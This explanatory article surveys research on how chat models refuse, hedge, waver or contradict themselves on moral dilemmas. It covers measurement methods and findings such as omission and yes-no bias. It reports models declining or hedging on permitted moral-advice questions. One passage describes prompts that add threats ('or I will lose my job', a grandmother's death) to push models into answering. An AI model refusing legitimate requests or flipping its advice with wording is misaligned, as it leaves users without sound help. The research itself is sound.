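# Moral reasoning in GPT-4-class models: inconsistency, indecision and refusal to take positions on dilemmas

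## What counts as inconsistency, indecision or refusal on a moral question?

People ask assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for moral advice, such as whether to report a friend or whether a promise still binds. When researchers began putting such questions systematically to the chat models behind these assistants, many models declined to answer or qualified their answers so heavily that no advice remained. Some recommended one course of action and then the opposite when the question was reworded, as ChatGPT did with a trolley case in December 2022. A model can show one of these behaviours without the others, though people often lump them together as "the model won't take a position".

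### Moral dilemmas

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person faces a dilemma when morality requires each of two actions and the person can do either but not both. Many philosophers add that neither requirement may override the other. Plato's example of returning a borrowed weapon to an owner who has lost his mind fails that stricter test, because protecting people plainly matters more than returning the weapon. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between fighting the Germans and staying with a mother who had only him, is a much better candidate. Philosophers dispute whether any case passes, and Kant and Mill both assumed that a sound moral theory would leave no genuine dilemmas. Tests of chat models don't need such a strict definition, so here a moral dilemma means a choice in which each option faces a serious moral objection and reasonable people disagree.

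The standard examples come from the trolley problem, which grew out of a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the bystander is on a bridge over the track and can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man in front of it. In outcome-based ethics (consequentialism), the rightness of an act depends on its results, which favours acting in both cases because one person dies instead of five. In duty-based ethics (deontology), an act can be wrong because it breaks a duty or violates someone's rights, so diverting the trolley can be permissible even if using a man's body to stop it is forbidden.

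Most people approve of flipping the switch but disapprove of the push from the footbridge. Psychologists call the footbridge a "personal" dilemma and the switch an "impersonal" one. In-Mind's glossary entry *moral dilemma* links personal dilemmas to stronger emotional reactions and more duty-based judgments. Philosophers disagree even about the switch, the easier case. In a 2009 survey, 68% would switch, 8% would not, and the rest held some other view or could not answer.

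Models show the same pattern. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave both versions to eight systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Seven endorsed the switch, and six of those rejected the push. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed both, arguing that the numbers had not changed. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in either case.

### The models, and how they produce an answer

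Much of the research on this subject concerns GPT-4-class models, meaning chat models of roughly the ability of OpenAI's GPT-4, released from 2023 to early 2025. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and had no equal for almost a year. Comparable models followed in 2024, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in February, Anthropic's Claude 3 in March, OpenAI's GPT-4o in May, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and Meta's Llama 3.3 in December. By the end of that year, 18 organisations had models that outranked the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard, according to *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* by the software developer Simon Willison (2024).

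Newer generations have since replaced GPT-4-class models. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-5.1, one of GPT-4o's successors. By November, OpenAI's *Changelog* listed GPT-6 models.

In pretraining, these models learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. That text contains arguments on every side of most moral questions, and the models learn to continue any of them. Post-training then makes them into assistants, using example conversations, human ratings of replies, or written principles. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate replies and training makes the kinds they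 favour more likely. Some refusals are therefore deliberate, and OpenAI's launch statement, which Willison (2023) reproduced, listed "refusing to go outside of guardrails" among GPT-4's improvements.

In the last step, sampling, the software picks each next token using the probabilities the model has computed for every candidate. A setting called temperature controls the choice: at 0 the software always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model at temperature 1 recommends "report it" in 70% of runs and "keep quiet" in 30%, two people who send it the same question will get opposite advice 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Careful researchers therefore either set the temperature to 0 or run each prompt many times before they attribute a changed answer to changed wording.

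### One question, five replies

In one everyday case, a user has found out that a colleague, whose father is dying, has been claiming hours on her timesheet that she did not work. The replies below are invented.

| The user asks | The model replies | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Should I report her? | I'm an AI and can't advise on personal moral decisions. Your HR department may be able to help. | Refusal |
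| Should I report her? | Some people would put honesty towards the employer first. Others would put compassion first. It depends on your values and your workplace. | Hedging |
| Should I report her? | She is taking money she hasn't earned, and a report could cost her the job when she can least afford it. Having weighed the two, I don't think either option is better. | Indecision |
| Should I report her? | Yes. Other people are paying for those hours, and it will be worse for her if this comes out later. | Verdict |
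| Should I keep this to myself? | Yes. She is in the worst month of her life, and a few hours' pay isn't worth her job. | Opposite verdict: inconsistency |

A verdict is a statement of which option is right or should be taken. A refusal declines the moral question altogether. Hedging answers it with qualifications or a survey of views, so that the verdict is weak or missing. Indecision engages with the case and still picks neither option, and asking for a coin flip would count too. (The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a distinction worth keeping in mind here: not knowing which of two duties prevails does not show that neither does. "I can't tell" and "they are equal" are different claims, though both count as indecision.)

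A model is inconsistent only when it gives verdicts that cannot all be right to questions that are morally the same. The last two replies are inconsistent when taken together, but either would be a respectable answer on its own, so a user who asks once cannot notice the problem. The six models that approved the switch and rejected the push were not inconsistent in this sense, because many ethicists think the two cases really differ. Nor would a model be inconsistent if it changed its advice on learning that the colleague had been padding her hours for years.

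In practice, the boundary between refusal and hedging causes the most trouble. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the propositions of a political questionnaire, with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and then read 100 of the replies that picked none of the four. In 95 of them the model disclaimed any ability to hold an opinion, but only 6 of the 100 refused to answer, while 63 argued both sides of the proposition and 22 argued one side. Counting every disclaimer as a refusal would therefore overstate refusals. The same coding problem arises with moral dilemmas and larger models, though the percentages may differ because the propositions were political and some of the models were small.

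### Why the behaviours are independent

Suppose two models each answer the timesheet question 600 times, 100 times in each of six wordings, and both recommend reporting in exactly half of the runs. The first splits 50–50 under every wording, so it is undecided but perfectly consistent. The second always recommends reporting under three of the wordings and always recommends silence under the other three, so it is completely decisive under each wording but about as inconsistent across them as a model can be.

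Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, designed measures that separate these two. They wrote 680 ambiguous scenarios and 687 clear-cut ones (should a driver stop for a pedestrian?) and gave them to 28 models in six question forms, sampling at temperature 1. Uncertainty is the entropy of a model's choices within each question form, $H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, averaged over the forms. It is 0 when the model always picks the same action within each form, 1 for an even split, and about 0.7 for an 80–20 split. Consistency is 1 minus the average divergence between the choices under each form and the choices pooled over all forms. The first imaginary model scores 1 on both measures, and the second scores 0 on both.

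On the clear-cut scenarios, three small OpenAI models were certain of their answers, but those answers changed with the order of the options and the question template. Some small models from Google and the BigScience project were unsure of the answer, but unsure in the same way however the question was worded. All of these models were far weaker than GPT-4, so these results show that a model can be certain without being consistent, or consistent without being certain, but not how often this happens in better models.

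To say what a model "really" favours under all this variation, one needs the notion of a stance: the verdict a model leans to on a dilemma once effects of wording and format are averaged out. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, estimates it without asking for any choice. The model rates how acceptable each of the two courses is, under 24 combinations of scale and phrasing, and the stance θ is the average rating of one course minus the average rating of the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang then fits the model's answers to two-way questions with

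$$p_\pm=\sigma\left(\frac{\theta\pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of endorsing the first course under two opposed ways of posing the question, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The quantity m is how far the way of asking pushes the answer. The quantity s is how gradually the answer shifts as the stance moves from one side to the other, so a small s means a decisive model.

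Suppose a model leans slightly towards reporting the colleague (θ = 0.1), with m = 0.3. If it is decisive (s = 0.1), it endorses reporting 98% of the time under one phrasing and 12% under the other, contradicting itself. If it is indecisive (s = 1), the same push from the wording only moves it from 60% to 45%. A decisive model that leans strongly towards reporting (θ = 0.8) recommends it more than 99% of the time under either phrasing, so its susceptibility to wording would go unnoticed.

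Decisiveness (s) does not depend on temperature alone. Huang ran every trial at temperature 1, and s still ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across 23 configurations of ten recent models.

A refusal doesn't fit this scheme, since it supplies no verdict to average. It also isn't evidence that the model is neutral. Some of the models that Scherrer and colleagues tested refused a small set of scenarios, but answered when the prompt told them not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. Their answers could not have been predicted from the refusals. The study's scoring slightly blurs the difference between refusal and neutrality, because when a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in a particular question form, the researchers entered a probability of 0.5, the same score as for a model that found the options equal.

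### Forced choices and open questions

A forced choice is a test format that allows only listed answers, such as yes/no or A/B. In a typical example from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the prompt gives a dilemma and two actions, then instructs the model to "Answer with exactly 'Action 1' or 'Action 2' and nothing else". An open question lets the model answer in its own words. If the timesheet case were put in the forced format, the model could not give any of the first three replies in the table without disobeying the instruction. A model that would have surveyed both sides for an actual user would instead answer "Action 1", for example, and appear to have firm views.

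Using only open questions can lead to the reverse error. A model may have a clear lean but cover it with a disclaimer whenever the question leaves room for one, which would make it look as if it had no stance. But *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues that open questions bring out opinions that fall outside any list of options. In the timesheet case, the obvious one is to talk to the colleague first. Researchers can also add options to the list. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) added a coin flip to a choice between two patients, which gave respondents a way to express indecision. The models chose the coin flip far less often than people did.

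Studies disagree about how much the format matters in practice. Röttger and colleagues found large effects. When the prompt listed the four answers but did not insist on one, neither version of GPT-4 gave a valid answer to any of the 62 propositions, and insisting barely helped. When the prompt did insist, GPT-3.5, an older model, picked an option at least 80% of the time. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to write short opinion pieces with a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5, and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in the written one. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any proposition. However, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which answers stayed fairly consistent between the two formats, and notes that researchers who do find a difference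 disagree about its direction.

"Open" covers quite different requests, which probably explains part of the difference. *GYROval* also mentions a spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favored neither side. Huang's models wrote free text as well, but the prompt laid out two courses of action and asked for a decision, and 97.5% of some 23,000 replies chose one. Those models are also about three years newer than GPT-4, so the difference can't be attributed to the wording of the request alone.

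## How often do models refuse or hedge when asked for a moral verdict?

Most chat models released since about 2024 will make a choice when the prompt requires one, but some of them almost always take a neutral option if it is offered. Published rates of refusal and hedging range from 0% to 100%, and a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used.

### From plain answers to disclaimers, 2022 to 2024

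In December 2022, ChatGPT gave a non-committal answer to only 4 of the 62 propositions in the Political Compass Test, a political questionnaire that Röttger and colleagues later used. In *AI in the Gray*, Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues (2023) put the same propositions to six OpenAI models in May 2023, at temperature 0. They sorted the replies into direct answers, empty ones, and "moderated" ones, which open with a stock line about being an AI language model without opinions. For example, when asked to pick one of four levels of agreement with protectionism, gpt-3.5-turbo instead described what economists on each side think. Later models generally gave a larger share of moderated answers, except for text-davinci-003, which took sides far more often than the trend would predict. Some of the oldest models often returned nothing, perhaps because they could not follow the format.

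The same researchers also took about 2,800 topics from the debating site Kialo and asked each as a plain question, with no answer options and no instruction to choose. An older model, text-davinci-001, answered yes when asked whether everyone should have the right to decide when and how to die. Each successive model gave fewer such yes-or-no answers, again except for text-davinci-003. Microsoft's Bing AI, which ran on GPT-4 and could search the web, gave more of them than gpt-3.5-turbo, so a stronger underlying model did not always mean more hedging.

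Ghafouri and colleagues treat the trend as progress, a sign that newer models better understand which topics are controversial. The counts can't show this, because a model trained to attach a disclaimer to anything contentious would produce the same curve even if it understood the controversy no better.

A moderated answer can still favor one side. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ghafouri (2023) reports that the team counted the arguments gpt-3.5-turbo offered for each side. The counts were almost equal on economic questions, but libertarian arguments clearly outnumbered authoritarian ones on social questions. A reader would therefore have come away leaning libertarian on social questions, even though the reply never stated that position.

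By January 2024, the disclaimers were nearly universal in OpenAI's models, at least on this questionnaire. When Röttger and colleagues did not require a choice, GPT-4 gave no valid answers and the two versions of GPT-3.5 gave one between them. Other developers' models varied a lot. Two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, chose an answer 71% and 76% of the time, while Meta's Llama 2 models ranged from 6.5% to 45%.

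The researchers then told the models to pick one option, first without a threat, then adding "or I will lose my job", and finally adding that the user's grandmother would die. One version of GPT-3.5 complied more as the threats grew. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instruction but stopped answering when the researchers added threats.

### Disclaimers that end in a verdict

On moral dilemmas, the disclaimer has usually been easier to get past. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) presented 12 scenarios to ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet through the ordinary web interface, ranging from the trolley problem to keeping the cash in a lost wallet. Occasionally a model declined with the words "As an AI, I do not have personal feelings, moral preferences", but it chose when a standard follow-up asked it to pick from the available options. The researchers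 don't report how often they needed the follow-up, and their results list the models' eventual choices without mentioning that some began as refusals.

Neuman and colleagues asked each of eight models to analyse a dilemma and, if it did not choose, asked it for a clear decision. They recorded a refusal only if the model still did not choose. Three kinds of recurring disclaimer often delayed a choice but rarely prevented one: that moral dilemmas have no universally accepted solution, that the model has no personal preferences, and that context could change the judgment.

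The eight models each faced the switch and footbridge cases and two further dilemmas, and only two of the 32 responses were still refusals after the follow-up. Both came from Mistral Medium 3.1, in the two trolley cases. All eight models agreed that Heinz, a man who cannot afford the drug that would save his wife, may steal it. All eight also named someone to leave behind when a lifeboat had room for eight of nine people. Mistral Medium 3.1 chose the elderly grandmother, though it had declined to say whether it would pull a lever. It's hard to find a principle that explains this combination, and the wording of the individual prompts seems a likelier cause. The models are also a generation newer than GPT-4, and the study does not test whether older models would have given way as easily.

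### When the prompt demands a choice

Several studies ask for a direct answer from the start. In *Can We Trust Them?*, Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025) gave 24 models 70 short ethical cases with two options each and the instruction "Respond your choice with no explanation". They coded each reply as one of the two options or a refusal. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini refused none of the 70 cases, both Gemini 1.5 models refused 3, and Mistral Large refused 5. At the high end, the base version of the smallest DeepSeek model was recorded as refusing 51.

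Many of the replies coded 0, and so counted as refusals, were probably just confused or cut short. Base models have had no post-training, so nobody has taught them to decline moral questions, yet the six in the study averaged about 23 refusals each, compared with 8 for the chat versions of the same models. Some models that the researchers class as "uncensored" also had high counts, including 34 for the smaller WizardLM. Replies were also limited to 30 tokens, roughly 20 words, so a model that began with a preamble could run out of room before it reached a choice. When the researchers reworded the cases, most of the refusals turned into answers, including 34 of the 51 from the small DeepSeek model.

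In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave 85 models up to 640 vignettes about a self-driving car with failed brakes. When a reply contained no valid choice, they asked again, up to ten times in all. Many apparent refusals were formatting failures, in which the model had answered but not in the required layout. Most models averaged fewer than two attempts per vignette, but even a model that failed on 45% of its attempts would average only about 1.8. The researchers also noticed that small changes to the prompt could shift the response rate considerably.

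A model can hedge and still give a valid choice. When asked whether to save two homeless people or two executives, the model reasoned in one reply that a coin flip would be morally preferable, but chose the homeless people because it had no way to flip a coin. The study counts this reply as a decision, as the format requires.

The most detailed figures for newer models come from *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026). They took 100 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should report a friend who bullies students, and assigned a race and gender to four people who might be the person described. In separate questions, the model had to say whether a given individual could fit the description ("friend bullying students in class") and which option to follow if that individual were the person described. In a second version, the model had to work out each person's race and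 gender from a logic puzzle. The study counted any reply outside the permitted words as an abstention.

| Model | Could this person fit the description? | Which option should be followed? | Which option, with identity hidden in a hard puzzle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 3.0% | 91.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 17.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.2% | 12.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
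| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

Gemma declined to answer 99.2% of the time when asked whether, say, an Asian woman could be the bully, with no evidence either way. This figure is easy to misread, because declining is sensible here and the question doesn't call for a moral verdict. When asked to choose between the options, Gemma abstained 12.4% of the time, and 11 of the 14 models in the study abstained 0.2% of the time or less.

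Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, is the outlier. It almost stopped abstaining when the race and gender labels were moved into a puzzle. The dilemmas stayed the same, so the visible labels must have triggered most of its abstentions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's abstention rate rose from 0% to 9.4% with the same change. Some of that rise may reflect formatting errors rather than moral reluctance, because badly formatted replies count as abstentions and the puzzle gives a model much more to write about.

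Race and gender labels don't fully explain Gemma's lack of usable answers, however. Shafiei and colleagues also ran the dilemmas without mentioning race or gender, once with the consequences of each option spelled out and once without. They could compare Gemma's two decisions on only 9 of the 100 dilemmas, against 97 or more for most other models. Gemma apparently gave no usable answer in at least one of the two runs for nearly all the rest.

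In Huang's tests of ten recent models, 4.3% of the main trials were flagged as refusals, mostly on two dilemmas about veterinary care. By contrast, 118 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 121 flagged replies discussed the dilemma but declined to answer a moral question on a numerical scale, most often when the subject was assisted suicide. Someone asking for advice would not have considered those replies refusals.

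### How researchers decide what counts as a refusal

Researchers code replies by keyword, by hand, or with another language model as judge, and each method goes wrong in its own way.

A keyword filter detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used a list of such phrases, checked by hand for each model, to class about 72% of all responses as full refusals. A language model then sorted the rest. Keyword filtering works when refusals are repetitive, but it would fail on "I cannot decide this for you, but in your place I would report her", which opens like a refusal but contains a clear verdict.

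Human readers can disagree about whether a reply is a refusal. Two members of Röttger and colleagues' team labelled the 100 replies that had picked none of the listed answers. They always agreed on whether a reply contained a disclaimer, but disagreed about what else it did in 18 cases. In 10 of those, one reader saw a refusal and the other did not, which is more than the 6 replies finally counted as refusals.

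Model judges make large studies affordable, but their accuracy depends on how clear the replies are. In the same study, GPT-4 sorted opinion pieces into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and matched the human labels on at least 99% of 200 replies. These pieces were easy to classify because the prompts had required a clear stance.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 datasets, including the moral scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues wrote. It counts a reply as an abstention if the reply avoids a direct answer, for instance by expressing uncertainty or adding caveats. Its judge, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time. A 12% error rate matters a great deal when abstention is rare. If a model abstains on 5% of questions and the judge mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of direct answers, the measured abstention rate would be about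 16% (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12).

Even a perfect judge would need a rule for mixed replies. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) classifies replies like "I do not endorse this, but I suppose you could" as partial refusals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias* also counts a reply as a partial refusal if it does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer. By that rule, many of the answers Neuman and colleagues collected would be partial refusals, even though nearly all of them ended in a choice.

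*RefusalBench* (2026), which tests requests about biological research, illustrates how much the definition of refusal can affect the measured rate. The same replies yield a refusal rate of 30.2% under a strict definition and 47.3% under a lenient one that adds partial compliance and non-responsive replies. No study has published a comparable pair of figures for moral dilemmas. The gap could well be wider there, because caveats are a normal part of moral advice. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by recording separately whether each reply contains a disclaimer and whether it gives a verdict.

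### What happens when the prompt offers a way out

Some studies rule out hedging before the main experiment begins. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), a study of altruism, offered models three options in a pilot: favour yourself, favour the other person, or balance the two. Every model chose "balanced" every time. The study then dropped the middle option, told the model that it was advising a friend, and required a single-letter answer. This was a reasonable way to get usable data, but the published choices come from models that favoured neither side when they were allowed to choose balance.

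In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave neutral answers when allowed to. They asked 24 models which of two values matters more, drawing on a list of 16 that includes truthfulness and privacy, and then used 3,000 dilemmas in which such values conflict. In both parts, models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". On the abstract comparisons, the least neutral model gave one of these answers 48.2% of the time, and the most neutral always did. On the dilemmas, results differed by model family. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly chose a side, Gemma 3 4B called the options equal in about 70% of cases, and Mistral's 8B models were neutral in nearly all. In the forced format that Shafiei and colleagues used, an 8B model from Mistral never abstained.

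Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced choice hides a great deal of real uncertainty. But giving models the option to abstain can itself lead them to abstain, even on questions they can answer correctly.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small commercial models, one each from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, on 1,000 logic questions with definite true-or-false answers. The models first answered with only those two options. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word had almost as large an effect. One model, offered "Cerulean", wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". When asked afterwards why they had abstained, the models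 nearly always answered that the question was unanswerable.

The researchers then removed the third option from the questions on which the models had abstained. Accuracy on these was about 66%, where guessing would give 50%. A model that could answer a third of the questions correctly and guessed at the rest would score about the same. The third option therefore stopped the models from giving some answers they could have given, but a good part of the abstention probably reflected real difficulty. Ling and colleagues take the result as proof that the models could have answered, which is a stronger claim than it supports.

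It is uncertain how far this effect carries over to moral dilemmas, because they have no answer key. But the effect was strong on questions with two answers and slight on those with four, and most dilemma tests offer two. Some of the neutral replies that Mahajan and colleagues counted are therefore probably a reflex.

Neutral replies can't all be a reflex unrelated to how strongly the model favours one value over another, because discarding them made the remaining answers more informative. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in every abstract comparison, its ranking of 16 values barely matched the ranking implied by its forced choices in dilemmas (a correlation of about 0.2). When it could reply neutrally, and the researchers ranked the values using only the comparisons it did decide, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

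The kind of extra option matters too. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* the models mostly ignored the option to flip a coin. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 15 models the two original actions plus a compromise and a reframed version of the problem, and the models often took the compromise. Choosing a compromise is still a verdict, but a two-option test could not have recorded it.

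### Ordinary chat

Researchers have studied how models answer when forced to choose far more than how they answer in ordinary conversation. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test and found that 10 used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the listed answers. Most dilemma studies from 2025 and 2026 do the same. There seems to be no large, recent count of how often a current model gives a verdict when someone simply asks, "Should I report her?"

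The Kialo questions come closest, but they date from May 2023 and cover economics and science as well as ethics. Röttger and colleagues compared open writing with multiple choice, and GPT-3.5 took neither side in 8.7% of its open pieces and 1.9% of its multiple-choice answers. They insisted on a stance in both prompts, so the 8.7% is a lower bound for hedging in open text and a poor guide to the usual rate. Huang also asked for a decision in the free-text prompts, so those results have the same limitation.

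There is some indirect evidence that newer models hedge less. On the AbstentionBench questions, models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than versions without it, and often gave a definite final answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues count this as a failure because they selected questions on which abstaining is the better response. But most of those questions concern missing facts or false premises, so the average is weak evidence about how models answer moral questions.

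## Does the answer change when the same dilemma is reworded?

Yes, but how often depends on what the new wording changes. GPT-4 gave fairly stable answers when researchers reordered the options or asked it to reply with a letter instead of a sentence. Later models of its class often reversed their advice when researchers asked about the opposite option, so that "yes" now meant what "no" had meant before. Researchers have also compared the reasons models give under different wordings, but contradictions between reasons are harder to define.

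### Same options, different format

Scherrer and colleagues used three question templates in their MoralChoice survey. In "A/B", they labelled the two actions and asked the model for a letter. In "Repeat", they asked it to copy out the action it would take, and in "Compare", they asked it, yes or no, whether it preferred one action to the other. They wrote each template in two versions with the actions in opposite orders, for a total of six question forms.

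A model produces text, so the researchers first had to turn replies into choices. "A", "(A)" and "I would tell him" can all express the same choice, and the *action likelihood* adds up the probabilities of all such replies:

$$p_z(a)=\sum_{s\in c(a)}p(s\mid z(x))$$

Here $z(x)$ is scenario $x$ written in question form $z$, $a$ is an action, and $c(a)$ is the set of replies that express a choice of $a$. OpenAI and Anthropic did not give outsiders these probabilities for GPT-4 and Claude, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten replies per question form for each ambiguous scenario and five for each clear-cut one.

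The *action entropy* is simply the entropy $H$ of these probabilities under one form. *Question-form consistency* compares the probabilities under each form with their average over all forms, $\bar p$:

$$C=1-\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\sum_a p_z(a)\log_2\frac{p_z(a)}{\bar p(a)}$$

The inner sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when a form produces the same split as the average and grows as the two splits differ more.

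One of the survey's scenarios concerns a friend at work who won a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's contributions. You can tell the colleague or keep quiet. Suppose a model answers ten times under each of three forms, with these invented results:

| Question form | Replies that choose "tell" | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B | 9 of 10 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
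| Repeat | 8 of 10 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Compare | 4 of 10 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Average | 7 of 10 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

The model's consistency is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. Pooling all 30 replies gives a 70–30 split, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The pooled entropy always equals the sum of the two averages in the bottom row, so the measures divide a model's overall uncertainty into indecision within each form (0.72) and disagreement between forms (0.16).

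The imaginary model mostly recommends telling under two forms and mostly recommends silence under the third, but its score of 0.84 is still far above 0.6, the level at which the researchers called a model consistent. The measure penalizes a change in the majority verdict much less when the model's answers to each form are split than when they are nearly unanimous. A model that always recommended telling under two forms and always recommended silence under the third would score 0.08.

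### GPT-4 in clear and ambiguous cases

GPT-4 met the researchers' thresholds for both certainty and consistency. In the clear-cut scenarios, only GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.1 consistently chose the commonsense action. The other models failed to do so most often in scenarios involving cheating and deception. For instance, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred faking a foul in basketball or dealing themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck.

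GPT-4 had an advantage on the clear-cut scenarios because it wrote them. The researchers instructed it to make Action 1 the choice a person with common sense would make. Human judges then removed any scenario they found ambiguous, so the answer key is reliable, but a model is still likely to do well on examples it wrote.

Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios, as the researchers expected, but GPT-4 was one of seven that usually had a clear preference, with replies that split roughly 80–20 on average. It also tended to prefer the same actions as two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between any two of the four. All four refused to help a terminally ill mother end her life, and all four would continue a revolution that would get some people killed. However, GPT-4 disagreed with the other three on whether to force a sick sister to take her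 medicine.

So GPT-4's answers were stable in both kinds of case, and showed stronger preferences in the ambiguous ones than the researchers thought they should. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that their three templates, all in English, cover only a small share of the ways people might ask.

Their average would also barely reflect one kind of change. In the Compare template, swapping the two actions reverses which one a "yes" endorses. Suppose a model recommends an action in 80% of replies under A/B and Repeat. Under Compare, it recommends that action in 63% of replies when a "yes" endorses it and in 97% when a "no" does. Its consistency over the six forms would be about 0.95, even though swapping the actions in the yes-or-no question changes how often it recommends the action by 34 percentage points.

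### When "yes" and "no" trade places

The next generation of models showed a swing of about that size. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Some prompts told the model to respond as a person in the situation would, and others asked for advice.

In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 cases. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The other nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral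 dilemmas, they endorsed inaction more often than people did.

The researchers call this lean towards inaction omission bias, which means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. People have it too. Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so rule-following can't be the whole explanation. The two are easy to confuse in the trolley cases, because the action that saves more lives also breaks a rule.

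404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in dilemmas about helping others, the models' choices depended on whether helping required action. When it did, the models chose to help about half the time, much as people did. When helping meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a hated job that benefits many people, the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average, while people still chose it about half the time.

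Yes-no bias is a tendency to answer a question and its opposite with the same word. In 404 Media's example, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model may say no when you ask whether to leave the call and help, and no again when you ask whether to stay on the call rather than help. The second answer contradicts the first because it implies that you should leave the call.

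The two biases can look alike, because "no" to "Should I do this?" is also a recommendation not to act. Asking about the inaction as well separates them. In the case of the colleague who pads her timesheet, three invented models might answer as follows:

| The model has | It says yes to "Should I report her?" | It says yes to "Should I keep this to myself?" | It recommends reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
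| Omission bias only | 20% | 80% | 20% of the time under either question |
| Yes-no bias only | 20% | 20% | 20% under the first question, 80% under the second |
| Both | 10% | 50% | 10% under the first question, 50% under the second |

A model with only omission bias gives the same advice however the user phrases the question. That advice may be too passive, though some duty-based ethicists would defend it. Yes-no bias has no comparable defence, because no moral theory makes the right choice depend on which option the question names.

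Cheung and colleagues found the yes-no bias in their second study, for which they recruited 474 people and rewrote the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. Most of the models leaned towards "no", so their advice flipped with the wording. People's answers also moved a little, but with no general lean towards "yes" or "no". The omission bias appeared again. They had registered their plans for this study and the next before collecting the data, which makes it less likely that they went looking for a pattern afterwards.

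The third study, with 491 people, replaced the textbook dilemmas with everyday ones adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Both biases persisted. According to 404 Media, the yes-no gap averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. A model that recommends an action 33.7 points more often under one wording than the other would give contradictory advice to at least a third of the people who asked both ways. The share could be higher, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

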